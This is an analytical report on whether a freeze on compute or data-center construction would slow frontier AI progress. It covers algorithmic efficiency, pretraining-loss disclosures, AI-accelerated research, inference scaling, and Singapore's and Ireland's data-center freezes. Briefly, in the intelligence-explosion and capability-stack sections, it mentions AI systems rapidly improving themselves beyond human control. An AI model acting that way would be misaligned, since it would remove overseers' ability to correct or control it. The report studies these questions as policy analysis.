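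The transformer's advantage quadrupled just because the researchers used thirty times as much compute, not because of any new invention. By extrapolation, the total gain from the old methods to the modern ones exceeds 20,000-fold at 10²³ FLOP. Most of that gain comes from switching to transformers and from better balancing model size with the amount of data. If this is right, much of the progress that seemed to come from steady new discoveries was the growing benefit of a few old ones, and that benefit would stop growing if training runs stopped getting larger.

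The 20,000-fold gain is extrapolated far beyond the experiments, though. It applies at a scale 100,000 times larger than the 10¹⁸ FLOP at which they stopped. The experiments also did not test better data or methods used after pretraining. A freeze would not take away gains that developers already have. A developer that can train at 10²⁷ FLOP today would keep the full benefit of the transformer at that scale.

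Davidson argues that the correction for future gains is small because companies probably remeasure their methods every few months, so growth in compute can inflate each estimate only slightly. Comparisons that span many years, like the one between LSTMs and modern transformers, have a much larger bias. In his invented example, the 2026 methods look 3.3 times as efficient partly because the developer also tripled its compute. With only the 2025 budget of 10²⁵ FLOP, they might match what the old methods could do with 2.5 × 10²⁵, a 2.5-fold gain. But the yearly correction compounds, so over three years these rates would give a 37-fold gain with growing compute and a 16-fold gain without it.

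Gains from better data may depend less on scale. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with combinations of public training recipes and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. With 10¹⁹ FLOP, which one H100 could perform in about eight hours, newer data improved efficiency 12-fold and newer recipes improved it 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they come to about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. If the compute needed had halved every eight months, the six-year gain would have been 512-fold. The scale effect that Gundlach and colleagues describe may explain part of the gap.

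Patel and Han argue that work on model design still mattered, because much of it kept very large training runs from failing or becoming too slow, which let developers use more compute. That work would help a developer less if its runs could not grow, but better data would still help. They also suspect that careful filtering helps small models more than large ones, so the 12-fold gain may not apply to frontier models.

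### The fall in pretraining loss

In late 2026 the two leading American developers published data that outsiders had never had. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text that was not in its training data. At each point in the text, the evaluator converts the probability the model gave to the actual next token into a penalty. The lower the probability, the larger the penalty. The loss is the average penalty, and perplexity is the same quantity on a different scale.

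Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers use this measure to set shared safety limits. As a first step, Pachocki published the losses of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the results. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, they report that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

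The table lists some of OpenAI's losses beside scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's capability index. The figures come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on both companies' data.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
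| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | Not known |

At the earlier rate, the fall from GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra would have taken about five years. It took less than two.

The data and the fitted lines can't be used to distinguish better algorithms from more compute, since both lower the loss. Steady growth in compute is an unlikely explanation on its own, because each tenfold increase normally reduces loss by less than the one before. But OpenAI's pretraining compute may not have grown steadily. The pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, while its research continued and its computing capacity grew. When it solved the problem around March 2026, it could apply two years of improvements and a large amount of unused capacity at once.

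That explanation fits the timing well. If it is right, the sevenfold acceleration is a poor guide to progress under a freeze, because a developer can catch up on two years of delayed work only once, and part of the gain would have come from compute. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) also mentions that the sample of code is small and that the figures may not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement.

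Loss also doesn't reflect most of the capability that reinforcement learning adds. GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same loss but are 22 points apart in capability. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but also a lower capability score. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that among reasoning models anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity still rises about half as fast as the best models' capability. Some of that gain requires extra compute for reinforcement learning or longer reasoning, so it is not all algorithmic. The sharp fall in loss since early 2026 has not brought an equal acceleration in capability, according to METR's analysis as 机器之心 reports it.

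### Frontier models below 10²⁶ FLOP

Anthropic's disclosure is more directly relevant to a compute cap because it includes a figure for compute. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, published its loss curve on December 4. According to 机器之心, loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and from 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026 to 0.225 for an unreleased model in November. Loss fell by about 0.018 a year in the earlier period and 0.043 a year in the later one, or 2.4 times as fast. The companies test on different text, so only this ratio can be compared with OpenAI's.

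On the same day, Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, some of them far less. These include models that advanced the frontier. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that he attributes much of the recent improvement to algorithms. The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026).

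Even 10²⁶ FLOP is less than a quarter of the estimated training compute of Grok 3, a much less capable model from early 2025. A run of that size would occupy about 19,000 H100s for 90 days, using 8-bit arithmetic at 35 percent utilization. Those chips need about 27 MW of IT power, so the whole site would fall below New York's 50 MW threshold.

"Most" leaves room for exceptions, however. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov notes that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP, so the outside estimates for Mythos, all well above that level, could still be right. A training-compute figure may also leave out a larger model that generated some of the training data. McCandlish's statement is still the best evidence that capability can rise a long way without larger runs.

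Kaplan goes further and thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run, 机器之心 reports. He expects AI to keep making research more productive, but he still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI development, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning need so much of it. If he is right, a freeze would limit Anthropic mainly through its total research compute, and much less through the size of its largest run. The fivefold annual growth in the largest runs would then be a poor measure of the freeze's effect.

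In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) objects to Pachocki's proposal for limits based on loss, partly because developers that cannot grow in one way put more effort into the others. This objection also applies to a construction freeze. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, summarizes the concern that a limit on pretraining would push developers toward reinforcement learning and give them time to find better training methods. Scarce compute would give them a similar incentive to use it more efficiently.

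### AI that speeds up AI research

If AI systems do more of the research, algorithms could improve faster than in the past. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of whether this has begun. Between August and October, METR staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, and held about 15 interviews.

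Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as between March 2024 and that month, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the result to 1.4. The scores mostly reflect tasks with clear right answers, so progress on less defined work could be slower.

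Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

This finding is only about the change in speed. Growing compute could still have produced much of the progress both before and after October 2025. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer used to gain 10 points a year, 6 from more compute and 4 from better algorithms, and now gains 20, with 6 still coming from more compute. More compute explains none of the acceleration, but a freeze that stopped compute growth would reduce the yearly gain to 14 points, which is still faster than the old pace. Anthropic has not published the real split.

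Large-scale reinforcement learning is a competing explanation for the acceleration. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's sped up by a similar factor in late 2025. Each company has had one such speed-up, so Anthropic may simply have gotten the benefits of large-scale reinforcement learning a year later. If so, AI assistance would explain much less of the acceleration, and there would be less reason to expect another one soon.

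Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Outsiders therefore cannot check the 80 percent guess or decide between the two explanations.

### Whether better algorithms need more experiments

Researchers disagree about whether algorithms would keep improving at near this pace if the supply of chips stopped growing. A new idea has to work in an actual training run, and developers use the largest share of their research compute for experiments and other work outside the final run.

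Small experiments can mislead, which is the best argument that experiments are a bottleneck. According to Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, has described many improvements that looked good at small scale and failed at large scale. Other methods show their value only in larger models. Training GPT-2 to reason would probably have been a waste of time, and researchers needed much larger models to find out that such training worked. If each new generation of methods needs larger tests than the last, researchers with a fixed amount of computing power will eventually run out of methods they can test.

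The table estimates how much a freeze could slow algorithmic progress by showing how much efficiency would grow in each year of it. Suppose that algorithmic efficiency rises in proportion to all the research compute a developer has ever used, and that this compute had been growing fourfold a year before the freeze, like OpenAI's total in 2024 and 2025. Efficiency would then also have been growing fourfold a year before the freeze.

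| Research compute during the freeze | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still grows fourfold a year | 4.0-fold | 4.0-fold | 4.0-fold |
| Grows 1.5-fold a year through chip replacement | 2.7-fold | 1.9-fold | 1.7-fold |
| Does not grow | 2.4-fold | 1.6-fold | 1.4-fold |

In the last row, efficiency grows only fivefold in three years, compared with 64-fold on the old trend. In that case, a freeze would slow capability gains through both smaller training runs and slower progress in algorithms. The slowdown in algorithms would build up gradually, because even a fleet that has stopped growing can run many experiments in its first year.

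The calculation assumes that compute is the only input to research, which the other side rejects. People and AI systems also choose the experiments, write the code and interpret the results. Anthropic has reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. METR's Thomas Kwa argues, in a post summarized in METR's *Notes*, that this implies coding agents alone have more than doubled what individual researchers can do. If AI gets better at picking experiments, the same number of chips will yield more discoveries. More efficient methods also reduce the compute each experiment needs.

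Small experiments can also be enough to find better algorithms. The Muon optimizer, a method for updating a model's parameters during training, succeeded in a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight H100s. Developers later used it to train the large Chinese models GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2. Ryan Greenblatt, whom Patel and Han cite, notes that many past improvements in training data look like ones automated researchers could find by testing one data set after another.

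Developers may even be able to run tests at full scale. If training a frontier model takes 10²⁶ FLOP, Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025 could have trained one in about a day and a half, using 8-bit arithmetic at 35 percent utilization. No developer would use its whole fleet this way, and parts of the work have to happen in sequence. But a company with that much capacity could run many large experiments a year without new chips.

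The extreme version of this argument is the software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve the algorithms behind their own successors faster and faster on fixed hardware. In the standard model, this can happen only if doubling cumulative research effort more than doubles efficiency. If efficiency less than doubles, progress slows down. Published estimates fall on both sides of that threshold, and Epoch AI thinks most are unreliable because they ignore the gains that come from larger training runs. Epoch AI leans toward the view that compute is a strong bottleneck, while Davidson expects the dependence of efficiency gains on scale to slow progress only slightly.

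*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic. This is the strongest recent evidence against the bottleneck view, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. Anthropic's compute was also growing quickly, which would make a shortage of experiments hard to see. No frontier developer has yet had to work for a year or more with compute that did not grow.

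The type of freeze determines how soon this dispute would matter. Under a permit freeze, research compute could keep growing for years as builders finished approved sites, so algorithms would improve much as they do now. Under a stop-work freeze that also banned chip replacement, developers would have to rely on existing chips almost at once. They would probably get a year or two of large gains from ideas they had found but not yet used in a released model. After that, a shortage of compute for experiments would slow algorithmic progress considerably, unless AI systems had become good enough at research to make up for it.

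## Moving compute from training to inference

Developers can also get better results from a trained model by using more compute each time it works on a task. None of the proposed freezes limits how long a model may work on a problem.

### Longer reasoning, more attempts, teams of agents

A model generates text one token at a time, and each token takes about two operations per parameter. If it has to answer at once, it can do very little computing before answering. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps first, so it can break a problem into parts, detect a mistake and try another approach. OpenAI's o1 made the method famous in 2024. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) reports that a hundredfold increase in inference compute raised o1's score on a high-school mathematics competition from around 20 to around 80 percent.

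A developer can also let the model try many times. If it solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

**1 − (1 − p)ᵏ**

A model with a 10 percent chance of solving a problem in one attempt has a 65 percent chance of solving it at least once in ten. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) point out in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* that the gain on a whole set of problems is usually smaller, because some problems are much harder than others. Suppose a model solves half the problems 20 percent of the time and the other half never. Its average success rate is also 10 percent, but ten attempts raise it only to 45 percent.

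Extra attempts help only if something can pick out the right one. Programmers can run tests, and mathematicians can use software that verifies proofs. For most other work, a second model has to judge the answers, and it makes mistakes too. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) finds, in a simplified mathematical model, that extra attempts are a better use of compute than extra training if the judge is good and the task is easy enough. The advantage shrinks as tasks get harder.

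Agents are models that carry out long tasks with software tools. Teams of them can use even more compute on one project by dividing the work, doing the parts in parallel and reviewing one another's results.

### How much inference replaces a larger training run

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a simple formula for the trade-off:

**accuracy ≈ f(α log C_train + β log C_test)**

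C_train is training compute, C_test is inference-time compute, and f is a function that rises with both. α measures how much a tenfold increase in training compute helps accuracy, and β measures the same for inference-time compute. To maintain accuracy after a tenfold cut in training compute, a developer must multiply inference-time compute by 10^(α/β).

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) gives the best recent estimate of that ratio, based on public test results for many models. To score 70 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, one group of models needed about 111,000 tokens, while models with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million. The paper reports this difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25-fold, but the two token counts differ by only 14-fold, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude. Both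 figures fit an older rule of thumb that a model trained with one order of magnitude less compute needs one to two orders of magnitude more at inference.

The table applies this range to a developer whose training runs stop growing instead of becoming five times larger each year, as they would have if the trend had continued.

| Time without growth | Missing training compute | Tokens per task needed to make up for it |
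|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5-fold | 6 to 10 times as many |
| 2 years | 25-fold | 40 to 90 times as many |
| 3 years | 125-fold | 270 to 860 times as many |

The last row may not be achievable. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* notes that the trade-off often works over only a few orders of magnitude, and Ruiloba Portilla found that scores stopped rising beyond a certain number of tokens in every period examined. But that analysis covered single runs of each test, so making many attempts with a good checker could extend the range.

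Whether more inference is cheaper than more training depends on how often people use the model. Suppose a model took 10²⁷ FLOP to train and uses 1 trillion parameters for each token. A task of 100,000 tokens then takes 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The developer wants the performance of a model with five times the training compute:

- Training that model takes 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If its size grows with the square root of training compute, a common rule, each task then takes about 4.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.
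- Keeping the old model and using 6 to 10 times as many tokens takes no training, but each task requires 1.3 to 1.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

The larger model takes less total compute, counting both training and inference, after 3 to 6 billion tasks. A popular chatbot could handle that many within months, but a company that wants to solve a thousand hard research problems never would.

Extra inference compute is also a weaker substitute for training compute on hard tasks. Ruiloba Portilla compared two open-weight OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger model took nine times as much compute to train, and it gained about five times as much from extra tokens on a test of scientific programming. The smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, one of the easier tests. Each comparison rests on only two reasoning settings per model, but the larger model generally had the advantage on harder tests,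 which are closer to the abilities that a freeze on frontier AI is meant to slow.

Developers can also design a model for heavy inference from the start. A budget of 140 billion operations per token allows one attempt by a 70-billion-parameter model or 70 attempts by a 1-billion-parameter model. Roberts and colleagues conclude that a developer planning many attempts should train a much smaller model on far more data than usual. They fitted their formulas to 106 models with fewer than a billion parameters each, so the best balance at frontier scale could be quite different.

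### Reinforcement learning is training made of inference

Reinforcement learning makes it hard to separate training from inference, because the model learns from its own attempts at tasks. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm, 2026) divides the compute into generating attempts, scoring them and updating the model.

In reinforcement learning, generating attempts takes most of the chip time, though not necessarily most of the operations. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) counts two operations per parameter for each token the model generates and six for each token of ordinary training. If every attempt led to an update, generation would account for a quarter of these operations. But chips run at lower utilization when they generate text. Denain and Wu assume utilization of 5 to 20 percent for reinforcement learning and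 15 to 35 percent for pretraining. If utilization were 5 percent for generation and 35 percent for updates, generation would take 70 percent of the chip time.

Frontier developers rarely publish reinforcement learning's share of their training compute. Before the first reasoning models, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for all later training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). The article cites an estimate that compute for later training could then grow tenfold every four months, which would match pretraining in eight months. A commenter on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* thinks reinforcement learning compute had almost caught up with pretraining for Grok 4 and possibly for GPT-5. Cursor used more compute on reinforcement learning for its coding model Composer 1.5 than on pretraining the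 base model, according to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026).

Such rapid growth can happen only once. When reinforcement learning takes 1 percent of a developer's training compute, tripling it adds 2 percent to the total. When it takes half, tripling it doubles the total, and a developer under a freeze would have to find the extra chips elsewhere.

Reinforcement learning also works better on a stronger base model. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained small models on human chess games and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose from 5 to 32 percent as total compute grew. Models with more pretraining improved faster during reinforcement learning, and a test of a 1-billion-parameter model in mathematics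 showed the same pattern. A freeze that held back pretraining would therefore also reduce the gains from reinforcement learning.

### Why models stopped growing, and why they started again

OpenAI's recent history shows that a developer can make substantial progress without much better pretraining. Its pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from reasoning and post-training. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used GPT-4o as their base model.

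GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, disappointed many users, and GPT-5 probably took less compute to train. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains that chips were scarce. Epoch AI's Josh You estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have occupied around half of them for three months. Josh You called that "pretty irresponsible", since OpenAI also needed chips for customers and experiments. Reasoning was a way to improve models with much less compute. By Epoch AI's rough estimate, it let developers reach the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining compute.

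The hardware for running models also favored smaller ones. Chips have to read a model's parameters from memory as they generate text, and spreading a very large model over many separate servers slows each answer. Vladimir Nesov estimates in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* that this limited models to about 1.3 trillion parameters on H100 servers. Racks of GB200s, which closely link 72 chips, raised the limit to about 27 trillion.

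Developers returned to larger models sooner than expected. You's forecast was that no new pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP would happen until 2027, but Nesov estimates that the largest models of 2026 took about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP and have around 10 trillion parameters. OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall quickly with GPT-5.3. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits "big bets" on pretraining as well as reinforcement learning. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI's breakthroughs in mathematics began with a model whose loss was about 0.76, compared with 0.91 for GPT-4.

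The pause is good evidence that limiting pretraining alone would not stop progress. Further evidence is Ivanov's estimate that downloadable models still improve about half as fast when pretraining quality is held fixed.

But neither case resembles a freeze, because compute for everything else kept growing. OpenAI's fleet grew 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025, and much of its progress came from using more compute on reinforcement learning and inference. OpenAI also started with very little reinforcement learning, so it had easy gains that developers today have already used up.

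### Inference uses the same frozen chips

Extra inference also needs chips and power. At the end of 2025, half of OpenAI's fleet, running 8-bit arithmetic at 12.5 percent utilization, could have handled about 90 million of the earlier example's 100,000-token tasks a day. If each task had taken 6 to 10 times as many tokens, the same chips could have handled only 10 to 14 million. OpenAI would have had to turn most users away or give them weaker answers.

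Moving chips from research to inference would not help much. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between the two, so giving all of it to inference would have doubled the tokens available for each task. At the measured exchange rate, that is equivalent to a 1.6- to 1.8-fold increase in training compute, or about four months of growth at the trend of fivefold per year. The move would also have stopped work on the next model.

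But a developer doesn't have to divide inference evenly among its users. It could use a thousand times the usual number of tokens on a few valuable problems, including problems in AI research. A freeze would limit how many such problems it could work on at once, but would do little to stop the most important ones from getting all the compute the model could make good use of.

Developers can also run inference at sites that are poorly suited to pretraining, because each request is independent and can go to any building with enough chips to run the model. Reinforcement learning can use scattered sites in a similar way. Old sites are less useful for the largest models, since a 10-trillion-parameter model would run slowly on H100 servers, but they could still run smaller models or help train them.

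If a freeze allowed chip replacement, inference capacity could grow faster than training capacity. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The agent measure also accounts for memory and the links between chips, which affect how fast a model generates text. A ban on upgrades would prevent this gain at existing sites.

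Better methods are also making inference cheaper. Ord argues that reinforcement learning helps mainly by letting models make good use of longer outputs, so every gain raises the cost of each later use. Epoch AI replies that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. On FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27 percent in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December, at about a third of the total cost even with its higher price per token.

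A five- to tenfold fall in cost would roughly pay for the extra tokens needed to replace a year's growth in training. A freeze would probably slow that fall, though, because some of it comes from newer chips and some from small models trained on the output of larger ones. Developers would have had these savings anyway, so they don't cancel the loss from the freeze.

### Using one model's answers to train the next

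A developer uses compute to find a solution once and can then train the next model on it. That model learns to produce similar solutions with fewer tokens, so the developer can use the saved compute on harder problems. Ord (2025) stresses in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that the consequences of more inference depend heavily on whether developers use it for customers or for training inside the company.

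This loop could weaken a freeze more than giving customers longer answers would, because it uses inference to make lasting improvements to new models. Ruiloba Portilla calls the evidence for it circumstantial. Inference is getting cheaper and developers are building smaller models, which both make it easier to generate training data, but outsiders cannot see how much of a new model's improvement comes from training on its predecessor's answers.

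The chess experiments give some evidence about whether a model can learn anything new this way. On hard puzzles, reinforcement learning sometimes led the model to choose correct moves it had almost never chosen before, but it also reinforced wrong ones. It barely raised the share of puzzles that the larger models solved at least once in 16 attempts. Much of the benefit therefore came from more reliably finding solutions the models could already find, which saves inference compute but does less to extend what they can do.

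### The "capability stack" argument

A supporter of moratoria has argued that they would limit only part of what makes an AI system capable. The argument divides AI into a "capability stack" of six layers:

| Layer | What it includes | Does a freeze limit it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The base model | Yes |
| Post-training | Reinforcement learning and other later training | Yes |
| Inference | Longer reasoning and repeated attempts | Yes |
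| Agent software | Programs that let a model use tools and edit files | Barely |
| Context | Prompts, instructions and retrieved documents | Barely |
| Digital environment | Data and services designed for AI agents | Barely |

The upper three layers are mostly text, ordinary code and ideas. The program around an agent may be only a few hundred lines long and cannot be detected by satellite, yet changing it can greatly change the same model's score on programming tests. Early evidence suggests that written instructions for a particular kind of work raise agents' success rates by about 16 percentage points. One researcher achieved the highest score at the time on the ARC reasoning test mainly by searching for better prompts.

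A tool that reliably checks a model's answers makes extra compute more useful, but the developer still has to supply that compute. If a model is right half the time, a reliable checker and a second attempt raise its success rate to 75 percent for about twice the compute. If the model solves a task only 1 percent of the time, it needs about 300 attempts to have a 95 percent chance of success.

The argument's author cautions that the largest gains from prompts and agent software may come early, so a fixed model might become only two or three times as capable in practice, rather than ten times. Testing these improvements also takes inference compute, though far less than training a frontier model. The author had little success with teams of coding agents and suspected that the agents needed smarter models, but wrote this before the current generation of models.

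*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) describes a similar division of work, in which pretraining gives a model knowledge, later training gives it access to that knowledge, and the software around it helps apply it. On that view, better software could keep making AI more useful for years under a freeze, particularly in workplaces that use today's models badly. It would help less with problems that today's models cannot solve in any number of attempts. The stack argument nonetheless comes from a supporter of moratoria, who expects one to greatly reduce the risk of AI systems rapidly improving themselves beyond human control.

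## What the freezes in Singapore, Dublin and Amsterdam did to capacity

Singapore, Ireland and Amsterdam have all restricted new data centers for years, and their records are the closest we have to a test of a construction freeze. All three freezes let projects with earlier approvals continue, as a permit freeze would. None stopped work at half-built sites, so they can't show what the Sanders bill would do.

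The freezes are imperfect natural experiments. Governments imposed them because land or grid capacity was running short, and those shortages would have slowed construction anyway. The official statistics count megawatts or electricity use, so they leave out the extra computing that newer chips get from the same power.

### Singapore's pause on state land

In 2019, Singapore's government told the industry that it was pausing the growth of data centers. It stopped releasing state land for them and stopped their development on existing state land, according to the trade and industry ministry (MTI, *Written reply to PQ on new data centres*, 2021). The ministry was reacting to a surge in approvals. In the five years to early 2021, the government had approved 14 data centers with 768 MW of IT capacity on state land, up from 12 centers with 307 MW in the previous five years. The communications ministry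 later described a "three-year pause" to study how the industry could grow within the country's climate commitments (MCI, 2024).

During Singapore's freeze, operators could still build facilities the government had already authorized, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Singapore selects Equinix, Microsoft, AirTrunk and GDS for 80MW data center trial*. Data Centre Magazine's *Singapore invites applications for new data centres* reports that they also completed some expansions.

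Electricity use by Singapore's data centers kept rising at first, from 2.75 terawatt-hours in 2019 to 3.40 in 2020, an increase of 24 percent, according to the Ministry of Communications and Information (MCI, 2021). Their share of national consumption went from 5.3 to about 7 percent. The ministry linked the rise partly to the pandemic, which moved more work and shopping online.

Existing sites had plenty of room for that growth. The 2020 figure equals a constant draw of about 390 MW, including cooling. A year later Singapore had more than 70 data centers with about 1,000 MW of IT capacity, according to MTI's *Written reply to PQ on data centres* (2022). Some of that capacity may have opened in 2021, but much of the 1,000 MW must have been unused or lightly used.

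Singapore's growth since 2021 is harder to measure. MDDI (2026), the successor to the communications ministry, put total capacity at more than 1,400 MW in February 2026, but that figure may include cooling, while the 2021 figure of 1,000 MW covered IT capacity only. Capacity grew by about 40 percent if both figures cover IT only, but it might hardly have grown if the newer one includes overhead such as cooling. With overhead of 40 percent, 1,000 MW of IT capacity would need 1,400 MW in total.

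Electricity data suggest that at least some of the growth was real. *Energy Consumption*, from Singapore's energy regulator, EMA, shows that the information and communications sector used 12.3 percent more electricity in 2024, while national consumption rose 4.0 percent. The sector includes telecom companies as well as data centers, so this is only a rough indicator.

### Johor and the tenders

Much of the demand that Singapore turned away seems to have gone to Johor, the Malaysian state just across the strait. By December 2024, Johor had 11 projects with a total planned capacity of 2,248 MW, according to The Star's *Data centres in Malaysia use 434.5 megawatts, says Tengku Zafrul* (2025). That is more than twice Singapore's IT capacity in 2021, but most of Johor's planned capacity was not yet in use. Malaysia's data centers drew 434.5 MW in total, and those around Kuala Lumpur had a capacity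 of only 108 MW, so Johor probably drew about 330 MW or a little more.

Malaysian data centers have since grown quickly:

| Date | Power in use | Power approved or declared for running sites |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 435 MW | Not given |
| June 2025 | 603 MW | 1,276 MW |
| April 2026 | 1,102 MW | 2,050 MW |

The June 2025 figures come from EdgeProp's *Data centres consume only about half declared power capacity*, and the April 2026 figures from EdgeProp's *Malaysia's data centres using only half approved power, water capacity, says minister* (2026). Use grew 2.5-fold in 16 months, or about twofold a year. The figures don't show how much of this growth Singapore would have hosted without a pause, because Johor also has cheaper land and a global AI boom was under way by then.

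Malaysia has also restricted new data centers that are not linked to AI because of concerns about water and electricity (Amin, 2026, *Non-AI data centre investments curbed over water, energy concerns*). AI sites are still welcome. The government expects data centers to use a third of the country's electricity by 2035, up from 7 percent now (Ikram and Achariam, 2026, *Data centres guzzle one third Malaysia's electricity 2035*).

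Singapore replaced its pause in July 2022 with tenders for small amounts of capacity. In its announcement of the first tender, the Economic Development Board (EDB) said it wanted efficient data centers that would also strengthen Singapore as a regional hub. A year later it awarded about 80 MW to four operators, according to EDB's *Four data centre proposals selected as part of pilot Data Centre*. Mingtiandi's *Singapore picks AirTrunk, Equinix, GDS and Microsoft in data centre pilot programme* reported that the tender drew more than 20 bids and that officials hoped to allocate more capacity within 12 to 18 months.

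The next tender opened almost two and a half years later, in December 2025. By then the government had set a goal of adding at least 300 MW of capacity, according to MTI's *Written reply to PQ on Electricity consumption when data centres' capacities rise* (2025). Koh's *Singapore approves 200MW data centre expansion with green energy* (2026) reports that the government allocated 50 MW each to four operators in August 2026, choosing them over more than 16 other proposals, and that they promised to get over half of their power from green sources. EDB's *Four data centre proposals selected as part of second data centre* (2026) calls the allocation provisional.

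Singapore now has no fixed ceiling on capacity, but it allocates most new capacity through these tenders (MDDI, 2026). It may eventually allow considerably more capacity. W.Media's *Singapore mulls allocating land on Jurong Island for data center park* describes a plan for up to 700 MW on an island used mainly by the petrochemical industry.

### Dublin and the Irish grid

Ireland's freeze worked through the electricity grid. In November 2021 the national energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU), directed the companies that run the grid to offer a data center a connection only if doing so was consistent with the needs of the electricity system. The regulator maintained that a moratorium would be inappropriate and contrary to government policy, but *CRU publishes long awaited final policy on data centre connections*, by the Irish law firm William Fry, concludes that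 the criteria were strict enough to create one in practice. The direction applied nationwide but mattered most around Dublin, where most of the country's large data centers are.

The direction restricted new offers. A data center that already had a connection agreement could still be built, and a running one could increase its use up to the limit in its contract. Both happened on a large scale, as figures from CSO, Ireland's Central Statistics Office, show:

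| Year | Electricity used by data centers | Growth over previous year | Share of Irish consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,490 GWh | 14% | 9% |
| 2020 | 3,030 GWh | 22% | 11% |
| 2021 (direction in November) | 4,012 GWh | 32% | 14% |
| 2022 | 5,273 GWh | 31% | 18% |
| 2023 | 6,339 GWh | 20% | 21% |
| 2024 | 6,973 GWh | 10% | 22% |
| 2025 | 7,663 GWh | 10% | 23% |

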